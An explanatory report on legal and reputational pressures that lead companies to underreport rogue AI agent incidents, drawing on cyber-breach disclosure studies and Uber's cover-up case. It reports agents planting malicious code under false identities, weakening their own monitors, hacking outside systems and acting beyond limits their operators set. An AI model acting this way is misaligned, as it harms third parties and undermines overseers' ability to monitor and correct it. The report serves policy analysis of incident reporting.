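# Reputational and legal pressures to underreport rogue AI activity

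## What rogue AI activity is, and how a company decides whether to report it

An AI agent is software built around a trained AI model that takes actions towards a goal, such as running commands, opening web pages, sending messages and sometimes making payments. The companies that train these models, called developers, test them on long tasks with little human supervision. Agents often work on servers rented from another company, called a compute provider or host. Occasionally, an agent does something that nobody told it to do and that crosses a limit set by its operator. Significant actions of this kind are called rogue AI activity. The word "rogue" does not imply malice or any particular process inside the agent.

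Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* describes one example, a July 2026 test in which the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, set advanced agents a cybersecurity challenge. The institute found unauthorised real-world activity in 10 of 122 runs, with 19 actions in all. One agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and used false identities to press the project's maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and investigators found no resulting harm. The institute had allowed internet access and disabled some safeguards to see the agents' full capabilities, so the results don't measure how often products on sale would act this way.

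The institute published its findings on 4 August. A government laboratory has fairly little to lose by doing that, but a company that disclosed the same behaviour in its own model might lose customers or end up in court. Companies are often the first to know of such incidents. In *AI Goes Off Script*, Fischer and Presta (2026) find no US federal law that clearly requires companies to report them, and conclude that companies themselves decide how, when and what to report. The result may be underreporting, which here means that companies report fewer incidents than occur, whether because of concealment or for some other reason.

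### The federal definition

On 16 October 2026, three US agencies published voluntary guidance on these events: the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards; the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA); and the National Security Agency (NSA). The guidance, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), calls them "SI control incidents". SI stands for "super intelligence". ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains that an executive order directs federal agencies to use that phrase in official communications where they would previously have written "artificial intelligence".

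A control incident is an event in which one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that breach limits the operator set to define the task or maintain human oversight. The limits can be "explicit or implicit", so an action may count even if nobody forbade it in writing. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an adversary directed the action. The agencies therefore treat an agent's actions as instructed if it follows commands that an attacker hid in a web page (a prompt injection), or if someone deliberately built a backdoor into the model. An incident doesn't have to affect anyone outside the company, so an agent that disables its own logging inside a sealed test environment could qualify.

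The agencies separately define a control near-miss as an event that did not become a control incident but presented "a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of one. If an engineer discovers that a supposedly offline test machine had a working internet connection that no agent had yet used, that is probably a near-miss.

Both definitions depart from the usual idea of a cybersecurity incident, in which a computer system or its data is the target. In a control incident, the AI system is the source. NIST workshop slides from May 2026 had already distinguished "AI as the object" from "AI as the subject". The categories overlap when an agent breaks into somebody's network, but a control incident need not involve hacking. The agencies' examples include moving physical machinery, contacting outsiders and making financial transactions, all without authorisation. *The Incident Report Is Becoming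 a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes an Anthropic model that filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website. This seems to fit the definition of a control incident, though the department said nobody had compromised its systems. A company that must report only cybersecurity incidents could therefore have a serious control incident and not have to report it to anyone.

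The weak point in the definition is the word "significant". The agencies name some factors that affect severity, such as what the agent did and how far it affected systems inside and outside the company, but they leave a common scoring scheme to future work and ask each organisation to set its own criteria in the meantime. So the company whose agent misbehaved also decides whether the misbehaviour was significant. The exclusion of prompt injection gives the company some further discretion, because investigators may need weeks to establish whether an adversary was involved.

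### Who holds the evidence

The developer usually has the fullest record, which covers the agent's steps in order, its written reasoning, and its calls to outside tools. According to the summary in National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the agencies want organisations to keep this material in tamper-resistant, time-stamped logs and to preserve the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) as far as an investigation needs them. But if an outside contractor ran the test, the contractor may hold the records of the test environment and its network traffic. A compute provider can tell which customer rented a machine and where that machine connected, but often can't see the agent's reasoning. The victim has its own access logs.

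Those last logs are particularly valuable as evidence. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* points out that agents have in the past weakened their own monitors, whereas the system on the receiving end creates its own log. It advises companies to treat an agent's account of itself as a claim that needs checking. Its author co-founded the security firm Mitiga and has a commercial interest in companies taking this advice, but the reasoning holds regardless, because a record that the agent could not alter is better evidence than one it could.

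Someone can hold the decisive record without recognising it. A host may see a burst of odd connections from a paying customer, and a victim may see a login from an unknown address. Neither has much reason to suspect an AI agent, and the developer, who could explain both, may not have looked. The Eurasia Review article points out that when a developer, a foreign evaluator, a cloud provider and a user share a system, a failure that one of them discovers may be relevant to the rest. The October guidance includes sharing timelines and transcripts with affected parties, and lessons with evaluation and infrastructure providers. The parties' duties to one another are less settled, and NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users among the subjects that still need work.

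### Three delays

Detection delay is the time from an incident until the company learns of it. Notification delay is the time from when the company learns of the incident until it tells the victim or an authority. Publication delay also starts when the company learns of the incident, but it ends when the company tells the public.

People who complain that a company "took months" often don't separate the time it took to detect an incident from the time it took to report it. Hoefer sees "at least three different clocks" in the case of a false tip that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police in July 2026. Anthropic detected the tip in late September, after 72 days by TechRadar's count, and the police learned of the problem in early October. They criticised a delay of roughly two months in detecting and reporting the tip, but nearly all of that time passed before Anthropic detected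 it.

When an OpenAI agent breached Australia's Medicare statistics portal, 84 days passed between the breach and notification, according to TechRadar. Fischer and Presta write that OpenAI waited a month after discovering the breach before it told the government, which leaves a detection delay of under eight weeks. The total delays in the two cases are similar, but only the Australian victim went uninformed for weeks after a company knew of the breach. In a separate case, Google took nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and Fischer and Presta write that it did so only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

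A long detection delay suggests poor monitoring, while a long notification delay suggests that the company chose to wait, which may be defensible. Either delay can do the victim the same damage, because the victim's logs may expire before the company notifies it, leaving it unable to check the company's account.

The date a company "learned" of an incident depends on what counts as learning. An automated monitor may raise an alert on Monday, an engineer may read it on Thursday, and the lawyers may accept the finding a month later. A company that wants its notification delay to look short will count from the date the lawyers accepted the finding, so anyone assessing the delay should ask for all the dates.

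### Four causes of silence

If an agent has broken into a stranger's server and the developer has said nothing, the developer may not have noticed. Participants at NIST's May workshop thought this a real danger because ordinary monitoring of networks, devices and user identities may miss unauthorised agent actions, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. Or the developer may notice the break-in late and disclose it then.

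The company may also have noticed the event promptly but classified it, perhaps in good faith, as too minor to report. California already requires companies to report "critical safety incidents", and New York and Illinois will do so from the start of 2027. Fischer and Presta judge that no AI breakout so far has clearly met the definition these states share. A compliance officer could therefore read the law correctly and conclude that the company had no duty to report a break-in at another company.

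The remaining possibility is withholding, in which the company knows of the incident and chooses not to tell those affected, the authorities or the public. Only withholding is concealment. Outsiders see the same silence in every case, and telling the cases apart requires company records, such as the date of an alert or the reasoning behind a severity rating. Even with those records, the distinctions are not sharp. A company that declines to pay for monitoring has in a sense chosen not to notice incidents. A rating of "minor" is more believable if the company wrote its criteria before the incident and has also applied them to less embarrassing events.

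Counts of known incidents are little help in estimating how many go unreported. A TechRadar article estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed roughly 30 cases between July and October 2026, about half of which reached an outside party, and that the true number is most likely over 80. But the higher figure is the writer's own tally of laboratory reports and documented instances, so it also rests on recorded events, and the difference of roughly 50 does not measure hidden incidents. Neither figure would include an incident that nobody noticed or that a company kept secret.

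### The reporting decision

Take a company that does know. Call the total cost of disclosing S. It has several parts:

- Customers may move to a competitor.
- Victims may sue, and a candid incident report may, as Hoefer observes, help them establish what the company knew and when.
- Regulators may investigate or impose new rules; the EU's AI Office opened an investigation after OpenAI had reported its agents' attack on the software platform Hugging Face, because it found the disclosure insufficient.
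- Investors may mark down the share price.
- A company about to sell shares to the public for the first time, as Anthropic was when it filed for a US listing in October 2026, may have to postpone the sale or accept a lower price.

The legal part of S could be smaller than executives fear. Fischer and Presta note that the main US anti-hacking statute requires proof of intentional access, which is hard to provide when an agent acted by itself, and they think companies are mostly not responsible for such hacks at present. But their argument covers only one statute, and a company's lawyers will still worry about negligence claims, which do not require intent.

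If the company withholds the incident and someone else reveals it, the company still incurs S, plus an additional harm K for having kept quiet. K might include a penalty for breaking a reporting duty and a loss of trust among officials and customers, who now wonder what else the company has withheld. Let p be the exposure probability, the chance that a withheld incident comes out.

Disclosure costs S for certain. Withholding costs S + K with probability p and nothing otherwise, so its expected cost is p(S + K). A company that counts only these costs withholds when

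p(S + K) < S, that is, when p < S/(S + K).

A company expects to lose less by staying silent when the chance of exposure is below the fraction on the right, and less by disclosing when it is above. The figures below are illustrations in arbitrary units, not estimates for any real company. The last two columns assume a 30% chance of exposure.

| S | K | Threshold | Expected cost of withholding at p = 30% | Cheaper course at p = 30% |
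|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 50% | 6 | Withhold |
| 10 | 40 | 20% | 15 | Disclose |
| 2 | 10 | about 17% | 3.6 | Disclose |

The threshold depends only on the ratio of K to S. A more serious incident that doubles both leaves the threshold unchanged, so there is no general reason to expect companies to be more candid about worse events, except that worse events may be harder to hide. If K is zero, the threshold is 100%, because a company that would be no worse off if its silence were exposed than if it had disclosed the incident loses nothing by staying silent.

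A government that wants more disclosure has three levers: it can make disclosure cheaper, make withholding dearer, or make exposure likelier.

Making disclosure less harmful to the company lowers S, as in the move from the first row to the third. US law already does something similar for ordinary cyber threats by protecting companies from liability when they share threat data. That protection may not last. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*, reported that a stopgap measure kept the law in force only until 11 December 2026, while banks, utilities and other industries wanted it extended through 2035. Aviation's protected reports also lower S, because the law at least partly bars their use against the person who files them.

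K is higher when withholding a report does the company more harm. A legal duty to report raises K if it carries a penalty, because staying silent is then an offence in itself. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* mentions a Senate bill that would make large AI suppliers to the Pentagon report security incidents within 72 hours. The October guidance is voluntary, so it doesn't raise K directly. It may do so indirectly, because the National Law Review article predicts that the guidance's practices will become the benchmark for judging whether a company behaved reasonably.

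Exposure is more likely, and p therefore higher, when evidence is spread among the developer, contractor, host and victim. Each additional party that keeps good logs and can recognise an agent's traces is another way the incident may come out. The agencies recommend independent outside auditors, who add one more. They also recommend a channel through which affected third parties can report to the company. This channel mainly helps the company detect incidents sooner, but it also makes it harder for the company to claim that it never knew.

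When p is very low, raising K is a poor substitute for raising p. Rearranging the inequality shows that a company does better by disclosing only if K exceeds S(1 − p)/p. With a 5% chance of exposure, K has to be more than 19 times S, and few penalties would be that large. With a 25% chance, K need only exceed three times S. If the only record of an incident is on the developer's own servers, threats of punishment will probably achieve little until someone outside the company can inspect that record.

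A fine for the incident itself, owed whether the company reports it or others discover it, adds to S. In the second row of the table, a fine of 20 would raise S from 10 to 30 and the threshold from 20% to about 43%. Such a fine may still be worth having because it gives companies a reason to prevent incidents, but it makes reporting them less attractive unless the regulator reduces the fine for companies that come forward. Lawmakers should also be careful about raising K. It applies mostly to companies that knowingly stay silent, so raising it without also requiring monitoring rewards companies for not looking for incidents.

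### What the calculation leaves out

Managers decide whether a company reports an incident, and their incentives differ from the company's. The head of a testing team may lose their job over an incident that would barely affect the share price. An executive who expects to sell shares after a stock-market listing has reason to care more about bad news this month than about exposure in three years. A manager who fears prosecution for a cover-up, however, may insist on disclosure even when the company expects to benefit from silence.

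This calculation also depends on knowing what happened, which the company usually doesn't in the first days. It may have found one strange login without knowing whether the agent accessed one system or fifty. Waiting for a full picture is a respectable way to avoid a false or embarrassing first report, but it also serves the company's self-interest in delay. OpenAI later conceded that it should have shared preliminary findings on the Australian breach sooner, instead of waiting to finish its internal investigation.

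Withholding several incidents raises the chance of exposure. Suppose a company withholds five, each with an independent 10% chance of exposure, and S = 10 and K = 40 for each. Each incident alone is well below the 20% threshold. But if the exposure of any one would set off an inquiry that uncovers the rest, the chance that all five come out is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%, and withholding them has a worse expected outcome than reporting them. A company that sees this in advance has a reason to disclose from the start. One that has already withheld four incidents is in a worse position, because reporting the fifth may prompt questions about the others.

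Finally, the calculation leaves out the effects on everyone else. A prompt warning lets a victim change its passwords, a host check its other customers, and rival developers find out whether their own agents can use the same route. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of slides from the agency's May workshop, distinguishes formal reports to an authority from the continuing exchange of safety knowledge, whose purpose it gives as "collective learning and prevention". Most of the benefit goes to people other than the company that shares the information. In the first row of the table, withholding saves the company 4 units on average, even if a warning would have spared others a loss of 50.

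## Cyber-attacks that companies withheld, and Uber's hidden breach

Known rogue AI incidents are too few and too recent to show how often companies hide them, or how much it harms a company when the truth comes out. Companies have been hiding ordinary cyber-attacks for much longer, and researchers can see what happened to the share prices of those listed on a stock exchange. In both cases, a few managers know something damaging that outsiders would struggle to find out. But a hacked company is a victim, whereas a developer whose agent breaks into somebody else's network is the source of the harm, and probably has more to lose by admitting it.

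In *Do firms underreport information on cyber-attacks?*, Amir, Levi and Livne (2018) studied 276 attacks on 156 listed US companies between 2010 and 2015. They combined records from the data vendor Audit Analytics with a community database called VERIS, and checked the dates against news reports and company filings.

### How the study identified withheld attacks

An attack counted as disclosed if the company announced it before outsiders discovered it, or at the same time. It counted as withheld if an outsider discovered it after the company had known about it for at least two days without announcing it. Attacks that outsiders found and the company called immaterial, meaning too small to matter to investors, formed a separate group. In 30 of these cases the company ignored the report, which legally amounts to calling the attack immaterial.

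The table gives the average change in share price relative to the market, measured from the day before investors learned of the attack. The longer period runs to 30 trading days afterwards, which the study calls a month.

| Group | Attacks | Three days | One month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosed by the company | 143 | −0.33% | −0.72% |
| Withheld, then revealed by outsiders | 47 | −1.47% | −3.56% |
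| Called immaterial | 86 | +0.27% | +0.95% |

Only the falls in the middle row are statistically distinguishable from zero. The flat prices in the bottom row suggest that most companies that called an attack immaterial were right, at least from investors' point of view.

The results were similar when Amir and colleagues required 14, 21 or 30 days of silence instead of two, which allows for companies that may need longer to find out what happened and fix the flaw. Even a company that withheld an attack for months counts as having disclosed it if it then announced it unprompted. In 20 of the 143 disclosed cases, the company waited at least two weeks. Investors don't seem to have minded, since those companies' shares rose by 0.46% on average over the following month. When outsiders revealed an attack that the company had known about for more than two weeks, the shares fell by 4.83%.

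### Why the gap is not the price of silence

In the decision rule, the 0.72% loss for disclosed attacks is an estimate of S, the cost of disclosing, and the 3.56% loss for revealed attacks is an estimate of S + K, where K is the extra harm from having kept quiet. Subtracting one from the other puts K at nearly 3% of a company's value, but this is valid only if the attacks in both groups were equally bad.

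The withheld attacks were probably no milder than the disclosed ones. On a severity index from 0 to 10 that accounts for the type of data, the number of records and whether the hackers used them, withheld attacks averaged 4.92 and disclosed ones 4.32. Where companies later gave a dollar figure for the damage, it averaged 1.81% of the company's market value for withheld attacks and 0.62% for disclosed ones. Neither difference is statistically conclusive, and the second is based on only 32 attacks, but both are consistent with managers volunteering the milder attacks and hiding the worse ones.

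Amir and colleagues tried to estimate how much of the fall remains after controlling for severity. Among 38 attacks with a damage figure, withholding was associated with a further three-day fall of about 2.3 percentage points. That estimate is only marginally significant, and the estimate for the longer period isn't significant.

The study also tried an approach based on the state in which each company was incorporated. Some 25 states and Puerto Rico required companies to report certain breaches to the state's attorney general. Incorporation in one of them should make a company more likely to disclose an attack without making the attack any worse. Companies incorporated there withheld 11.8% of attacks, compared with 19.0% for companies incorporated elsewhere. With this correction, the penalty for withholding disappeared, and the study concludes that withholding does not by itself lower returns.

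That conclusion is shaky. The three-day estimate implies an implausibly large gain from withholding, while the one-month estimate is a large loss that could easily be due to chance. Only 51 attacks hit companies incorporated in the stricter states, and a state's reporting duty often depends on how many of its residents a breach affects, not on where the company is incorporated. So K, measured in share prices, might be substantial or close to zero. If it is close to zero, the decision rule nearly always favours silence.

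Share prices are also a doubtful measure of S, what a company loses by speaking. *How do cyber attacks impact corporate balance sheets and income statements?* (Mutallimov, Etgar Itzhaki and Moore, 2026) matched 338 companies that had suffered publicly known attacks with 338 similar companies and compared their quarterly accounts. On average, the attacked companies' spending rose and their earnings fell, and both effects persisted. This working paper suggests that attacks do more damage than a few days of share trading would indicate. But the accounts don't isolate S either, because they include the cost of repairing systems, which a company has to pay whether or not it tells anyone.

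### What the 40% figure means

The study's best-known estimate is that managers disclose an attack once investors think there is a 40% chance that one has occurred. The estimate comes from a model that Ronald Dye published in 1985, in which only the manager knows about the attack and how bad it was. Investors who hear nothing allow for the possibility that the company is hiding an attack, so they lower the share price by the probability of a hidden attack (q) times the average damage of one.

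The manager therefore loses something even by staying silent. If the attack did less damage than the markdown, the manager does better to disclose it, and if it did more, to hide it. At the point of indifference,

damage at the threshold = q × average damage of a hidden attack.

Amir and colleagues used the 3.56% fall as the average damage of a hidden attack. They couldn't observe the threshold, only the average loss from attacks that companies disclosed, which was 0.72%. If those losses are spread evenly between zero and the threshold, their average is half the threshold, so the threshold is 1.44%. Dividing 1.44 by 3.56 gives q ≈ 40%.

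The result depends heavily on the inputs. It is 45% with three-day share prices and 69% with the companies' own damage figures. If the losses are not spread evenly, the one-month prices imply only that q is at least 20%.

The exposure probability p in the decision rule is the chance that somebody later reveals what the company withheld, and none of these figures measures it. The 40% describes what investors suspect while the company is still silent. A developer with a spotless reputation may arouse no suspicion even though a victim's logs make exposure nearly certain. Dye's model assumes that outsiders never discover what a manager hides, which in effect sets p at zero. Amir and colleagues defend this assumption by saying that discovery is very rare in practice, but their conclusion blurs the distinction between suspicion and discovery by moving straight from investors' suspicion to "the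 likelihood of independent discovery".

In the model, unlike in the decision rule, even a company that is never caught loses a little by hiding an incident, because investors mark down every silent company for what it may be hiding. Most AI developers have no share price, but their customers and regulators can reason the same way. As more rogue AI incidents become public, a developer that reports none may look less credible, and it will then gain less from staying silent.

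### Which companies stayed silent

An average of 14 financial analysts followed each company that disclosed an attack, compared with 10 for each company that withheld one. The companies that withheld attacks had also reported more weaknesses in their financial controls over the previous five years.

Companies also withheld more attacks when their top executives held a lot of company stock relative to their salaries. They withheld 33% of attacks, compared with 23% at companies where executives held less. These companies also tended to withhold their more severe attacks, a pattern that did not appear in the other group. This fits the worry that managers consider their own finances when deciding what to disclose. In a follow-up, Amir, Levi and Livne (2019) found that insiders traded on attacks their companies were withholding, and did so less where state law clearly required a report.

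It is less clear how lawsuits affect companies' decisions to withhold attacks. In *Do Firms Under-Report Information on Cyber-Attacks?*, a summary of their study for a Columbia Law School blog, Amir, Levi and Livne write that companies usually justify their silence by calling an attack immaterial, but that the true reason is probably fear of litigation, because lawsuits follow disclosure almost automatically. Yet high-tech companies, which the study treats as the most likely to be sued, made up 22% of the disclosing cases and only 9% of the withholding ones. A company can be sued over an attack it discloses or for concealing one, so a greater risk of lawsuits may encourage either choice. The study also acknowledges that high-tech companies may be better at finding and fixing breaches.

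### The attacks that nobody found

The 47 withheld attacks are only the ones that companies failed to keep hidden. Estimating p requires dividing 47 by the number of attacks that companies tried to hide, which nobody outside those companies knows. For example, p would be 47% if they tried to hide 100 attacks, but under 5% if they tried to hide 1,000. The attacks that stayed hidden may also differ from the known ones. They could be milder and so easier to overlook, or worse and so better hidden.

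Other counts of attacks are of limited use for estimating p. Public companies disclosed about 300 attacks in the six years, while Verizon, a telecoms company that publishes an annual report on breaches, counted more than 20,000 in the whole US private sector. Many of those will have hit private companies that had no shareholders to inform. Amir and colleagues used Verizon's industry totals to adjust for attacks that never became public. About 38% of attacks in the information industry were publicly known, roughly eight times the average, which implies an average of around 5%. The adjustment barely changed their results, but it corrects only for differences between industries. The 5% isn't an estimate of p because it includes attacks that companies announced themselves.

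Surveys have a similar problem. *The Dark Web and Capital Markets* (Brau, Itkonen and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey estimate that about half of companies have suffered a direct breach. It compares this with the only 35 urgent filings about material cyber incidents that the US securities regulator counted in 2022, from a pool of 7,416 companies and other filers. But the survey covers breaches of any size, and a company that filed nothing with the regulator may have told a state attorney general, so the gap between the two numbers doesn't show how many attacks were hidden.

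### Traces on the dark web

Brau and colleagues looked for evidence of cyber-attacks that doesn't depend on companies reporting them. Hackers often try to sell stolen data on the dark web, a part of the internet that people can use anonymously with special software. They want to sell quickly, because stolen logins lose their value once the company changes its passwords. The researchers counted weekly offers to sell data from companies on the New York Stock Exchange between 2020 and early 2025. Two of the five researchers work for Cyber Intelligence House, the firm that collects and sells these counts, so they have a commercial interest in showing that the counts are useful.

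The sample contained 215 breaches that companies eventually disclosed. Offers began to rise about six months before disclosure and typically peaked 16 weeks before it. That lag includes both the time companies took to detect the breach and the time they then took to disclose it. Of 977 disclosed breaches in a larger database, 385 had a recorded date for when the company became aware. In these cases, companies took an average of 42 days to discover the breach and another 89 to disclose it, so about two-thirds of the delay came after they knew. Companies that leave out the date may well behave differently.

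Hackers stole data belonging to 30 of these companies at around the same time through MOVEit, a file-transfer service. The first companies disclosed the theft four to five months later, and the largest group took more than a year. The date of the theft can't explain that difference. Some companies may have learned of it later than others, and some may have chosen to wait.

The researchers also found 245 "shadow breaches", which are surges in offers with no disclosed breach within a year. To count as a surge, offers had to be more than three standard deviations above the company's own average in at least three weeks out of four. The companies' shares fell by an average of 3.5% over the next five weeks.

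For 81 disclosed breaches, Brau and colleagues found that share prices fell by only 0.75% after the official announcement but by 5.25% after the surge on the dark web, which began 29 weeks earlier on average. If something similar happened in the older study, between 2010 and 2015, the 0.72% fall after disclosed attacks was small partly because some investors already knew about them. The true costs of disclosed and withheld attacks would then differ less, which leaves even less of the gap for K to explain.

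A shadow breach doesn't prove that anyone broke in, since sellers sometimes advertise old or invented data. It also doesn't prove that the company hid anything. Companies whose annual reports mentioned monitoring the dark web or similar cyber monitoring had a 42% predicted chance of disclosing, against 14% for the rest. Companies that choose to monitor may differ in other ways, but the figures suggest that companies often fail to disclose breaches because they aren't looking for them.

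Stolen data go on sale where outsiders can see them. A rogue agent that breaks into a server may leave nothing for sale, so outsiders would depend much more on the victim's logs to detect it.

### Uber's 2016 breach

Uber's case shows in detail how a company hid a breach. Hackers obtained the details of about 50,000 people from the ride-hailing company in 2014. In November 2016, while the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection regulator, was still investigating Uber's data security, hackers got in again. Tweakers' *Jury* describes how they found login details in the Uber engineers' code repository and used them to reach data the company kept on Amazon's cloud service. They took records of 57 million customers and drivers.

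Joseph Sullivan, Uber's chief security officer, learned of the theft that month. He had the two hackers paid $100,000 in bitcoin, and they signed non-disclosure agreements that falsely stated they had taken no data. The Record's *Appellate court upholds sentence for former Uber cyber executive Joe Sullivan* reports that he justified the payment as a bug bounty. Many companies pay such bounties to outside researchers who report security flaws so that the company can fix them, but these hackers had already copied millions of people's data, and the agreements bound them to keep quiet about it.

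Prosecutors also accused Sullivan of keeping the facts from colleagues who could have told the FTC. Uber paid $100,000 to lower the probability of exposure, which the decision rule treats as fixed. A developer could try to do the same by offering a rogue agent's victim a settlement on condition of silence.

The breach came out because Uber's management changed. Its new chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, announced it in November 2017, a year after Sullivan had learned of it. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Uber's Former Security Chief Convicted of 2016 Data Breach Cover-Up*, the company fired Sullivan and Craig Clark, its legal director of security and law enforcement. Khosrowshahi had not decided to hide the breach, but he would have become responsible for the concealment if he had said nothing. Any manager who hides an incident runs the risk that a successor will disclose it for the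 same reason.

In 2018 Uber agreed to pay $148 million to settle claims by all 50 states and the District of Columbia. That is 1,480 times what the hackers received, though the states might have demanded much of it even if Uber had not hidden the breach. If Uber had been publicly traded, the case would probably have counted as a disclosed attack under Amir, Levi and Livne's definition, because the company announced it.

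### The prosecution of Joseph Sullivan

Prosecutors charged Sullivan in 2020, and on 5 October 2022 a jury in San Francisco convicted him of obstructing the FTC's proceeding and of misprision of a felony, which means knowing that someone has committed a felony and concealing it instead of reporting it. The maximum sentences were five years in prison for obstruction and three for misprision, but the judge gave him three years' probation.

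On appeal, Sullivan's lawyers instead described the episode in their *US v. Sullivan 9th Cir Opening Brief* (2024) as a security incident that Uber resolved through its bug-bounty programme. At the hearing, one judge questioned whether such a programme could apply to this payment, according to Daily Journal's *9th Circuit panel skeptical of appeal by ex-Uber security chief*. In March 2025, the Ninth Circuit upheld both convictions in *United States of America v. Joseph Sullivan* (2025). The judges found that neither the bounty label nor the non-disclosure agreements removed the illegality, according to Courthouse News' *Ninth Circuit upholds conviction of ex-Uber security chief in data breach cover-up* (2025).

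Sullivan made two further arguments, both of which the court rejected, according to Bloomberg Law's *Uber's Ex-Security Officer Can't Shake Obstruction Conviction* (2025). He argued that the jury should have had to find a link, or "nexus", between his conduct and the FTC's proceeding. He also argued that if the obstruction consisted of withholding information, prosecutors had to prove that he had a duty to disclose it. The second argument matters beyond Uber because security managers often hold damaging information that no law clearly obliges them to volunteer.

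In November 2025 the Ninth Circuit amended its opinion and declined to rehear the case. Sullivan then asked the Supreme Court to review it, making the nexus argument, which other appeals courts had accepted. The Justice Department agreed that the law requires a nexus but opposed review, according to MLex's *US DOJ opposes high court review of Uber security officer's conviction* (2026). The Supreme Court denied his request at the end of June 2026, according to MLex's *Former Uber security officer denied US high court review of conviction* (2026).

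### Personal liability for concealment

The case showed that an executive can be convicted of a crime for hiding a breach that someone else committed. It is less clear how far this applies to rogue AI activity, because both convictions depended on circumstances that may be missing when an AI agent misbehaves.

Misprision requires a felony, and the two human hackers at Uber had committed one. If an AI agent breaks into a server by itself, there may be no felony to conceal, because the main US anti-hacking statute requires intentional access, as Fischer and Presta point out. Obstruction requires an official proceeding, and the FTC was already investigating Uber when the hackers breached its systems. If no agency is investigating a company, a manager there who decides not to mention an agent's break-in would probably commit neither offence, though other laws might still apply.

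Managers face much greater personal risk once an agency opens an investigation, because they may then go to prison for disguising an incident or misleading the investigators, even if doing so would benefit the company. A regulator can therefore make managers less willing to hide incidents by starting to ask questions, even if it is unlikely to find the incidents itself.

Prosecuting individuals may also backfire. Security staff who see a colleague convicted could put less in writing, which would leave investigators with fewer records, or turn down senior security jobs, which would leave companies with less capable people looking for incidents.

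The worry about keeping records is only partly persuasive. Sullivan got into trouble over a disguised payment, agreements containing a false statement, and what prosecutors said he kept from colleagues. If he had sent a dated message telling the people who dealt with the FTC what had happened, it would have been strong evidence in his favour. A security chief who reports incidents to superiors has good reason to keep proof of having done so.

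The objection is stronger for judgement calls. Suppose a manager honestly rates an agent's strange behaviour as minor, writes down the reasons, and learns two months later that the agent had entered a hospital's network. The note shows good faith, but also that the manager knew about the behaviour and did nothing, so a cautious lawyer might have advised against writing it. If the manager had followed that advice, automatic logs would still record what the agent did, but there might be no record of the reasoning behind the rating.

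A company can make the security chief's job less frightening by having a committee that includes its lawyers decide what to report. The chief is then not solely responsible for the decision. This also makes it harder for prosecutors to show that any one person chose to hide the incident.

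## The SEC's 2023 cybersecurity disclosure rule

When Amir and colleagues collected their 276 attacks, no US securities rule explicitly required a listed company to announce that it had been hacked. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the US stock market, introduced one in July 2023, citing persistent under-disclosure as one reason (SEC, 2023). The rule offers some evidence on whether a legal duty to report makes companies more open. It may also apply to rogue AI activity, since several AI developers and cloud hosts are listed companies.

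### What a company has to file

Listed companies use Form 8-K to announce important events between their regular reports. Under Item 1.05 of the form, a company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of determining that it is material. The company must describe the material aspects of the incident's nature, scope and timing, and any material impact it has suffered or is reasonably likely to suffer. It can leave out technical details that would hamper its response. Companies had to comply from 18 December 2023.

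An incident is material if a reasonable shareholder would be substantially likely to consider it important in deciding whether to invest. The SEC declined to set a dollar threshold. Damage to a company's reputation or customer relationships can make an incident material, as can the prospect of a lawsuit or official investigation. The SEC also told companies to resolve doubts in favour of investors.

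The four business days start when the company decides that an incident is material, not when it discovers the incident. Suppose a company discovers a break-in on Monday 5 October 2026 and concludes on Friday 16 October that it is material. It then has until Thursday 22 October to file. If it files that day, it discloses the break-in 17 days after discovering it, and the fixed deadline governs only the last six of those days.

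After discovering an incident, a company must decide "without unreasonable delay" whether it is material. The SEC's examples of unreasonable delay include putting off a board committee's meeting for longer than usual and extending the company's internal deadlines for rating an incident. A company that knows intruders have reached its most important systems can't postpone the decision until it learns the full extent of the damage. Outsiders may struggle to check whether a company decided promptly, because the final rule doesn't expressly require it to state when it discovered the incident, as the SEC's 2022 proposal would have.

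The US Attorney General can postpone a filing that would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety, first for up to 30 days and then for up to 30 more. In extraordinary circumstances, the Attorney General can add up to another 60 days if the risk is to national security. A company can't postpone a filing just because its investigation is unfinished.

Item 1.05 raises K in the decision rule, because a listed company that hides a material incident now also breaks securities law. The SEC limited this increase by letting a company that files late keep its right to use a simplified form for selling new shares, and by giving it some protection from liability under the main anti-fraud provisions. The SEC's rule also does little about notification delay, since the filing is for investors and Item 1.05 does not require the company to contact anyone else the incident has harmed.

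### Why disclosures rose

Companies disclosed more incidents after the rule took effect. *SEC Cybersecurity Incident Disclosure Report* (Smith, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists 75 disclosures by 48 companies between 18 December 2023 and 31 October 2024, and reports a 60% increase. Smith, Reed and colleagues analysed the filings for Paul Hastings, a law firm that advises companies on cybersecurity rules.

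Bloomberg Law's *Hack Disclosures Surged in 2024 After SEC's Rule, Report Says* (2024) gives a baseline of 30 incidents in the same period of 2023. A rise from 30 to 48 is exactly 60%, while a rise from 30 to 75 would be 150%, so the percentage probably counts each company once and ignores follow-up filings. Morrison (2025), in *Form 8-K Item 1.05 Cybersecurity Incident Disclosure Trends*, notes that more than 40% of the companies filed more than once about the same incident. If the percentage does count each company once, the increase is about 18 companies.

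Companies may have withheld less, hackers may have attacked more, or cautious companies may have reported incidents that the rule didn't cover. The Paul Hastings count can't distinguish greater openness from more attacks because it compares one year with the next and has no comparison group outside the rule.

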